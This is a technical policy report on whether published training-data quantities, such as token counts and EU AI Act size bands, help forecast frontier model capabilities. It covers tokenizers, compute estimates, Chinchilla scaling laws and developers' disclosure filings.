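# Can publicly disclosed training data quantities help forecast frontier model capabilities?

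## Tokens, parameters, compute and what a capability forecast is

A large AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, learns most of its behaviour from data. Its developer gathers an enormous body of text, often with images, audio and video, and adjusts the model until it predicts that material well. Some developers publish how much data they used, and European Union law now requires at least a broad size band for each modality, or kind of data. Models trained on more data have tended to be more capable, so a published quantity might help outsiders forecast what a new model can do, and in particular whether it can do something dangerous. How much it helps depends on what the quantity measures and on how good a forecast one could make without it.

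Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on smaller sets of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right. The same report attributes earlier capability gains largely to bigger models, more data and more computation in pre-training, but says gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. A pre-training token count does not cover post-training or computation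 during use.

### Tokens and tokenizers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. In one common method, the tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, until its vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. This keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into several tokens.

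Developers build tokenizers with different text samples, methods and vocabulary sizes, so the number of tokens in the same text varies between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for Fuyu, five for xAI's Grok and nine for Meta's early Llama models. A plain sentence ranged from 15 to 18 tokens. Across ten tokenizers, the number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and strings of digits. With the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers, a token averaged about 0.6 words for the 10,000 most frequent English words and 0.35 to 0.45 for words drawn at random from a dictionary, compared with the popular rule of thumb of about 0.75.

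The gap can be wider still with current models. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran the same 1,997 sentences of English news through seven tokenizers. Six of them produced 52,000 to 54,000 tokens, and the one in Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models produced 84,000. At that rate, English text that one developer reports as 10 trillion tokens would be nearly 16 trillion for another. The same content took 31% to 58% more tokens in French than in English, and in Hindi it took from 34% more (Google's Gemma 3) to more than four times as many (Alibaba's Qwen3). Working out how much text a token count represents therefore requires knowing the tokenizer and the mix of languages.

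A forecaster who had both could convert every count into characters. This would correct for differences in token length but not for the tokenizer's effect on the finished model. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, compared 14 small models with the same core design and training budget that differed only in their tokenizers. Average scores within a language spread over 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points. Part of that spread may come from vocabulary size, since a bigger vocabulary also makes a bigger model. Across 159 models, none of the proposed measures of a tokenizer, including compression, consistently predicted how well a model would do. The models had a few billion parameters at most, so the size of the effect in frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) is unknown.

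Tokens seen are all the tokens a training run processes, including repeated passes over the dataset, while unique tokens are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. In an example adapted from Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, a student who goes through 100 bird photographs five times has seen 500 photographs, of which 100 are unique.

### Parameters, compute, loss and benchmarks

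Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. A straight line on a graph has two, its slope and its height at zero. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models, estimates that training Llama 2-70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch calculated this in two ways. Multiplying chip-hours by chip speed, with the chips running at 40% of their peak, gave 7.7 × 10²³, and a standard formula using the parameter and token counts gave 8.4 × 10²³. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens for one epoch, or one full pass over the dataset, so the number of tokens seen here equals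 the number of unique tokens.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developer held out of training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the actual next token, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. For example, if the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, because longer tokens are harder to guess. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had to recombine the pieces of each word before they could compare models with different tokenizers.

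A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One example is SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of software problems. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a few simple tools. The best public set-up around the same model solved 62.2%. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and no fact about training data can predict the software's contribution.

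### Four things a forecast can aim at

Loss is the easiest target to forecast because it falls reliably as models, datasets and compute grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) treat this as established in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. But hardly anyone outside a laboratory cares about loss for its own sake.

An average over many benchmarks is harder to forecast but still fairly predictable, because the oddities of single tasks partly cancel out. Pimpale and colleagues rely on earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, who found that one weighted combination of benchmark scores, called PC-1 (first principal component), accounts for around 80% of the variation among models.

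Scores on individual tasks are much less predictable. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). In the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. A commonsense quiz that gave erratic results in one study scaled smoothly in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. Hu and colleagues tested the usual S-shaped curve for predicting scores from loss on 66 tasks. Its predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though they used the true later loss, which a real forecaster would not have. Both groups studied models that are small by current standards. Larger models are further complicated by the heavy post-training they usually undergo before release,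 and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute still differ substantially in reasoning, instruction following and specialist knowledge.

Whether a model will cross a dangerous-capability threshold is the hardest thing to forecast. Such a threshold is a level of ability, or of a stand-in for ability such as compute, at which a law or company policy requires extra safeguards. A compute threshold is simpler because it requires only an estimate of compute. An ability threshold usually concerns a few specific tasks, so forecasts are subject to all the irregularities just described, and the answer must be yes or no. An error that would be acceptable in a forecast of average performance can therefore leave it unclear whether a model will cross the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 60% on some test, the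 forecast for a new model is 55%, and such forecasts typically miss by 8 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, the model has about a one-in-four chance of being over the threshold.

### What the developer knows and what an outsider knows

A developer forecasting its own model knows the tokenizer, the data mix, the number of epochs, the loss at every stage and the plans for post-training. It can also measure the model's performance during training. Hu and colleagues cut the average error on those 66 tasks to 1.99 points with a method that used scores from the first fifth of each training run. Nobody outside the company can use this method on a closed model.

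Outside forecasters rely on what developers publish. Nearly all of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database have a publication date, but only 64% have a parameter count, 38% a training compute figure and 22% a number of training epochs. Those shares include decades of academic work, and compute figures are scarcer for frontier models. Pimpale and colleagues left compute out of their final forecasts because it is no longer publicly known for most frontier models.

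Outsiders estimate the figures that developers don't disclose, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* marks which compute figures came from the developer and which Epoch AI worked out. Epoch AI's *Estimation* labels its figures for compute, parameters and dataset size as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". "Confident" means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the "speculative" group. A factor of 1.6 between tokenizers looks minor next to a factor of 31, so a firm token count from the developer could be a real improvement on a speculative estimate.

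When other clues are scarce, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute relates to benchmarks. Using them to forecast benchmark scores would be circular.

### When a data figure helps

A training data figure helps if a forecast that includes it has a smaller error than the best forecast without it, on models not used to fit either one. The forecast without it can use release date, compute, parameters, price or the scores of earlier models. A correlation between token counts and scores is not enough, because newer models have tended to have both more data and higher scores, so release date would show much the same pattern.

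Release date alone predicts capability better than one might expect. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. Among reasoning models, which work through explicit steps before they answer, the record has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year. Extending that line to 3 December 2026 gives a record of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0, about as wide as eight months of progress. This forecast uses only the date, so a training-data figure would have to narrow the interval to improve on it.

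Release date is a poor predictor of capability for models that set no records. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 five days later. They scored 158.7 and 142.5 respectively, a gap equal to more than a year's progress at the frontier. Release date leaves far more variation in scores unexplained among these models than among record-setting ones, so data figures could add more to a forecast.

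Pimpale and colleagues ran the kind of comparison this question needs, but with compute instead of data. They backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to the older models and scoring its forecasts on later ones. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted PC-1 or Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were as follows.

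| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The best method used the date, but the researchers say the results are noisy because each test included so few frontier models. When they scored single inputs on all the models together, compute did better than date (10.2 points against 14.6). None of the six methods combined compute and date, so the backtest compares them only as alternatives. It doesn't show how much adding compute would improve a forecast that already uses the date, and the same question would need to be tested for token counts.

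*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) combines several public signals in one equation, fitted to the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation among all the models. Adding release period and developer left 32% to 47% unexplained, depending on the sample. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. These figures measure fit to past data, which is usually better than forecast accuracy, and the sample ends before most of the recent growth in post-training.

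In the same equation, tenfold compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Doubling the tokens at a fixed number of parameters doubles the compute, which would raise a model's score from 50% to roughly 56%. Resolving a twofold uncertainty in the token count would therefore move the forecast by about six points, and resolving the 1.6-fold tokenizer discrepancy would move it by about four. Neither change is negligible next to typical errors of 8 to 12 points. These estimates rely on an average across hundreds of models, however, which may fit any one of them badly.

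All this assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the model's compute and parameter count. Any two of parameters, tokens seen and compute roughly determine the third, so someone who already has reliable figures for compute and parameters learns almost nothing about the scale of a run from its token count. For a closed model, both figures are usually missing. A token count then adds information, but the forecaster still has to guess the parameter count to estimate compute from it.

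## What developers publish about their training data

For many closed models, the only official figure for the amount of training data is one of three very wide size bands, which the developer ticks on an EU form. California also requires developers to state how much data they used, but lets them choose their own ranges. A few developers publish an actual number, mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

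### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Open-source models are not exempt. Developers must use the European Commission's standard form, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The obligation began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to file for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has been able to order corrections and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

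For each modality in the training data, the developer ticks one of three bands.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

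Soundtracks count as video. For any other kind of data, the developer writes in an approximate size and a unit.

Developers estimate these totals after filtering and other pre-processing but before training starts. The totals are therefore closer to counts of unique tokens than of tokens seen, and they don't show how many times the model went through the data. They should cover both pre-training and post-training, but developers may leave out "dynamic datasets", which the form doesn't define. A company could plausibly apply the term to the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, since those don't exist before training begins. Developers don't have to name their tokenizer, even though the same English text can produce 1.6 times as many tokens with one tokenizer as with another.

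The rest of the form is mostly about where the data came from. Developers answer yes or no to whether they used public datasets, commercially licensed data, private data from other third parties, data from their own web crawlers, user data and synthetic data. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data in its modality, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped by amount of content. They don't have to give the share of each source, so a company that licensed one small archive and a company that trained almost entirely on licensed text would both answer "yes" for licensed data.

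The Commission deliberately made the bands coarse, and its own notice calls them "very broad". It wanted to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data while protecting developers' trade secrets. Forecasting was not among its stated aims, and a copyright holder has much less use for a total token count than a forecaster does. The advocacy group Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the form accepts approximate ranges instead of precise figures on dataset size, composition and origin.

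Two of the filing rules can also mislead a forecaster. A company that modifies an existing model reports only the data it used for the modification, so it may report a low band even if the original model was trained on a huge dataset. One summary can also cover several models if its contents would be the same for each.

### What developers filed

Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from the major developers, although many of them had released new models since the obligation began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had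 found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, just after enforcement started, and thought 20 were missing. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now shows 80 summaries found and 46 missing. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published a summary by early August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since done so.

The table gives the bands for seven frontier models and two open ones. The entries for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark and SmolLM3 come from Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, and the others come directly from the developers' forms.

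| Model | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Top | Top | Top | Middle |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Top | Top | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Top | Top | Top | Top |
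| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss National AI Institute) | Top | Middle | Middle | None |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | Top | None | None | None |

Only the size band for video changes across OpenAI's three filings. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists the middle band, while *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) list the top one. OpenAI's video data therefore passed a million hours between the first two models, but it could have grown by 1% or by a factor of fifty. The size answers for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are identical, so a forecaster with only those two forms would have no reason to expect any difference in capability.

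The figures in the GPT-6 Astra filing also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the Commission's rules, a developer that trains a model further must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the contents materially. But OpenAI would never need to change its answer on size, "more than 10 trillion tokens", because it stays true however much text OpenAI adds. It is also unclear where a lifecycle ends. The GPT-5.5 filing has the same wording, yet OpenAI filed separately for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the AI Accountability Lab could find no filing for GPT-5.6 Sol.

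Google went further and filed one form for a whole model family. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and everything built on it, including an image generator and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Such filings make it somewhat uncertain how many summaries are missing. For example, the AI Accountability Lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's summary as missing, but Google's form includes that model in the family. Anthropic files separately for each model or pair of models. The lab has found nine Claude filings and thinks six older Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, still need one.

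Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 marks audio and video as "Not applicable". It also lists speech-to-text models among the sources of synthetic data, which suggests that Anthropic turned some recordings into transcripts and counted them as text. OpenAI selects the top size bands for audio and video, for material that it "represented in part through transcripts". The difference between the two companies' audio entries may therefore be partly due to classifying similar data differently.

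The lab gave DeepSeek's filing for DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, one of the lowest pairs of grades on its list. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and the best grades went to small European developers such as Pleias. The grades measure how well a summary serves people who want to exercise their rights, so they are only a rough guide to its value for forecasting. DeepSeek is more open about the model's size. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

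Developers report all of this information themselves. The AI Office can check whether a form is correct, but no outside auditor confirms the answers.

Timing limits the usefulness of even accurate filings. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached the EU market in November and December 2025, but their filings are dated July 2026. Recent filings have been on time. Anthropic's form for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day of release, and OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before release. But developers need not publish anything until a model goes on the market, when outsiders can start testing it directly. That is too late to give advance warning of the model's capabilities, though a filing can still help forecast how the model will do on tests nobody has run yet, or how the developer's next model will do.

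### How much information a size band contains

Information theory offers a way to measure what a tick is worth. If a fraction *p* of models tick a given band, the average information in the answer is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

with the sum running over the bands. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three equally common bands would give 1.58 bits.

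In Maynard's snapshot of 11 models, developers ticked the top text band for six models, the middle band for five and the lowest for none. The entropy of this split is 0.99 bits. Three of the five models in the middle band are versions of Microsoft's Phi-4. Counting each developer only once changes the split to six against three, which lowers the entropy only slightly, to 0.92 bits.

The text band that a frontier developer ticks gives forecasters almost no information. All seven frontier models in the table above are in the top band, so within that sample the answer carries zero bits. Seven filings are too few to prove that every frontier model will be in that band. If one in twenty were in a lower band, the answer would carry 0.29 bits on average, and about three-quarters of that would come from the rare lower-band answers, because forecasters already expect the top band.

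All five middle-band answers in Maynard's snapshot belong to non-frontier models. The other two non-frontier models are in the top band, and this two-to-five split has an entropy of 0.86 bits. Even among non-frontier models, the band is a poor guide to capability. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is in the top band with Gemini 3 Pro, while the Polish model Bielik, with 11 billion, is in the middle one. As Maynard argues in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the top band has become the norm, and the form isn't much use to regulators because it puts 12 trillion and 50 trillion tokens in the same band.

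The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, in which ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, gives a rough estimate of how much that ambiguity matters. Two models in the top band could have the same number of parameters but be trained on 12 trillion and 50 trillion tokens. If the first scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, the equation would put the second at about 62%. That 12-point gap is at least as large as the typical error of the better forecasting methods. The middle band is more ambiguous, because its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. If the same equation held over so wide a range and a model at the bottom scored 10%, one at the top would score 72%.

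The other rows distinguish the models slightly better than text does. The image answers are identical across the seven frontier models, but for video five models are in the top band, one is in the middle and one is "Not applicable", which gives 1.15 bits of information. Much of that information is about whether the developer reports video at all, which is more useful for guessing what kinds of input a model handles than how capable it is.

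The answers about data sources also don't distinguish frontier developers from one another. Across the whole dataset, Maynard finds these answers more revealing than the bands, because developers of smaller open models often answer "no" to licensed, crawled or user data. But Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all report using all six kinds of source, and Google answered only three of the six questions. Even a complete set of answers needs some interpretation. On licensed data, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" and ticked that instead of "yes" or "no", and Maynard recorded this as a "yes".

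### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, a training-data transparency law that took effect at the start of 2026, applies to developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians, whether or not they charge for them. Developers must disclose how many data points their datasets contain, but they may give the number "in general ranges". The law sets no fixed bands or standard form, so each company decides how wide its range will be.

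The largest developers chose very wide ranges. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of "trillions of tokens". Anthropic's statement refers to "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Johnston points out in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that billions is far too low an order of magnitude, since Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Johnston also ran Anthropic's statement through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Johnston doubts that anyone at Anthropic looked into the company's data before publishing the statement.

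Anthropic's EU filing supports the point about scale. It reports a dataset of more than 10 trillion tokens, or 10,000 billion, so "billions" is technically true but greatly understates the size. Although the EU form is coarse, it gives a higher and firmer minimum for both companies than their Californian statements do. AB 2013 therefore adds nothing to a forecast of their models' capabilities once the EU filings exist. Other companies may follow the same pattern, since the law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many developers to model their statements on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

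xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The dispute then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency in July, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Even a complete victory for California would preserve only the right to demand "general ranges".

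### Token totals that developers have published

Developers can publish a specific number, and the EU form has space for one. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 17 trillion text tokens for Apertus 1.5. Maynard reports that Bria AI, which trains image generators, also wrote figures into its form, and that Moonshot AI published a total in its technical report on Kimi K2.5. Llama 3 is an older but useful comparison.

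| Model | Published total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | Pre-training dataset |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 15 trillion tokens | Text and visual tokens together |
| Apertus 1.5 | 17 trillion tokens | Text only |
| Bria 3.2 | Up to 19.2 billion tokens | Text; a further 479 million images |

These figures are far more precise than the bands, but they are not directly comparable. Kimi K2.5's total of 15 trillion tokens includes both text and visual tokens, so the text portion is smaller by an unknown amount. The Apertus form names the tokenizer used for its count, which builds on one from Mistral. A forecaster needs to know the tokenizer to convert the figure, and the forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name theirs.

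Apertus 1.5 also shows that even an exact token count is of little use for forecasting by itself. The same form lists 17 trillion tokens for both a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. If both were trained for the same number of passes through the data, the larger one took nearly nine times as much compute. By Mertens and colleagues' equation, it should score about 68% where the smaller one scores 50%. That difference comes entirely from the number of parameters. Open-weight developers publish the parameter count, since anyone who downloads the model can see how large it is, but most closed developers don't.

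### Which other signals are public

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that too few models had the necessary figures. Costa therefore audited 62 models, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, using evidence up to 12 August 2026. The audit checked which models had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

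| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model in the audit that came out in 2026. All the open-weight models had a compute figure, but none had a time horizon. Only seven models had both, and those seven cluster in one period. Costa could draw a smooth line through them, but couldn't tell from it whether the improvement came from compute, better algorithms, more data or extra effort at the time of use. The 62 models are a selection, so the exact shares would differ in a full census, but the split between open and closed models is so large that it would probably appear in a somewhat different selection too.

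Whether a developer discloses compute depends on its business model and on the date. Both are related to capability, so a forecaster can't safely treat the missing figures as random. A formula fitted to open-weight models and older closed ones may not hold for the newest closed models, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

The capability measurements also have weaknesses. METR supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, so an error in its methods would affect most of them. METR also revised its test. Costa compared seven models tested on both versions and found that when one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it tended to be about 2.3 times as long on the new one, though the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to 2.6. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of this difference between versions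 for progress.

Release dates are available for all 62 models, and Costa accepts that a forecast from dates alone may be useful where compute figures are missing. An exact token count would be most valuable for the 19 closed models without compute figures, because it could replace some of the missing information about scale. But exact counts come mostly from open-weight developers, whose compute outsiders can already estimate, while the leading closed developers report only a range with no upper limit.

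## From a token count to training compute and predicted loss

One formula estimates a model's training compute from its token count and number of parameters, and another uses the same two quantities to predict its loss.

### Training compute

The formula for compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens seen. The 6 comes from a count of operations by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Llama 2-70B, this formula came within about 9% of the estimate from chip-hours.

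*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compares 6*ND* with a fuller count of operations for six models. The fuller count ranged from 1% below 6*ND* to 10% above it. The formula omits most of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the same text. This was small enough for Kaplan and colleagues to ignore because their models read about 1,000 tokens at a time. At a million tokens, which some current models can handle, the omitted computation can exceed all the rest unless the developer reduces it. 6*ND* would then underestimate the compute for any part of training that used such long texts.

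In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *N* is then the number of parameters used for each token, called active parameters, as in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion, on 32 trillion. The estimated training compute is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash. Pro's compute is nearly four times Flash's, although its token count is only 3% higher. Using all 1.6 trillion of Pro's parameters would overestimate its compute by a factor of 33.

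The token count in this formula should be measured with the developer's own tokenizer and include repeats, because every token takes about the same compute to process, regardless of its length or whether the model has seen it before.

### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula for loss also comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is called the Chinchilla law after a larger model that they built to test it:

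*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and *B*/*D*ᵝ, the data term, is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast. With the published β of 0.28, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%.

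The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. They imply that about 70 tokens per parameter would be best, but the team trained Chinchilla on 20, and two of their three methods supported that ratio. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the law. The new constants imply a ratio of about 20.

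| Source of constants | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original researchers confirmed, and the paper had rounded β down from 0.2849. The rounding alone makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The new constants are still uncertain. The standard error of *B* is 1,293, more than half of *B*'s estimated value, although errors in *B* and β partly offset each other.

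The Chinchilla law replaced one that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The earlier law had no floor on loss, and it favoured bigger models over more data. With ten times the compute, it implied using 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens, whereas the Chinchilla law implies roughly tripling both. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, was typical of the older approach. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on almost every task.

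The Chinchilla paper attributed its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the way they had scheduled their training runs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes it mainly to how they counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers the model can work with, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law with small models and the same omission, they got almost the same advice as Kaplan and colleagues.

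### Ten trillion tokens against forty trillion

Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and its developer ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" on the EU form. A forecaster might estimate that the model was trained on 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. The two ends of that range give the following results.

| | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
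| Data term, original constants | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Predicted loss, original constants | 1.830 | 1.800 |
| Data term, re-estimated constants | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| Predicted loss, re-estimated constants | 1.898 | 1.884 |

The uncertainty about compute is large. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fourfold difference equals about ten months of growth.

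Predicted loss falls by only 1.7% with the original constants and 0.8% with the re-estimated ones. The larger drop, 0.030, is like raising the probability of the correct token from 50% to 51.5%. The effect is small because the data term is already small at this scale. Going from 100 billion to 400 billion tokens would have lowered the loss by 0.110 with the original constants, nearly four times as much.

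All these figures are extrapolations. A model with 400 billion parameters is about 25 times as large as the largest model in the original fit, and 40 trillion tokens is 80 times its largest dataset. Other formulas may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the effects of parameters and data interact. On one set of training runs, this law's errors at larger token counts were less than half those of the Chinchilla form, though the two were about equally accurate on the most distant extrapolations.

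Small differences in loss can still matter for what a model can do. Most of the 1.83 is the floor, which no amount of training can remove. The extra 30 trillion tokens would cut the loss above the floor by about a fifth with either set of constants.

The predicted loss difference between 10 trillion and 40 trillion tokens is a little over half the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, whichever constants one uses. With the original constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's, and with the re-estimated constants it is 0.026 lower. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The extra tokens wouldn't necessarily add four points to a frontier model's score on a test today, because scores don't rise in a straight line as loss falls, and Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm than Gopher. But a forecaster who ignores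 a loss difference of 0.03 could miss a real difference in ability.

### What the count adds to other figures

The token count is most useful when the number of parameters is known, as it is for open-weight models. It then determines both the compute and the data term, so it removes all the uncertainty in the table above.

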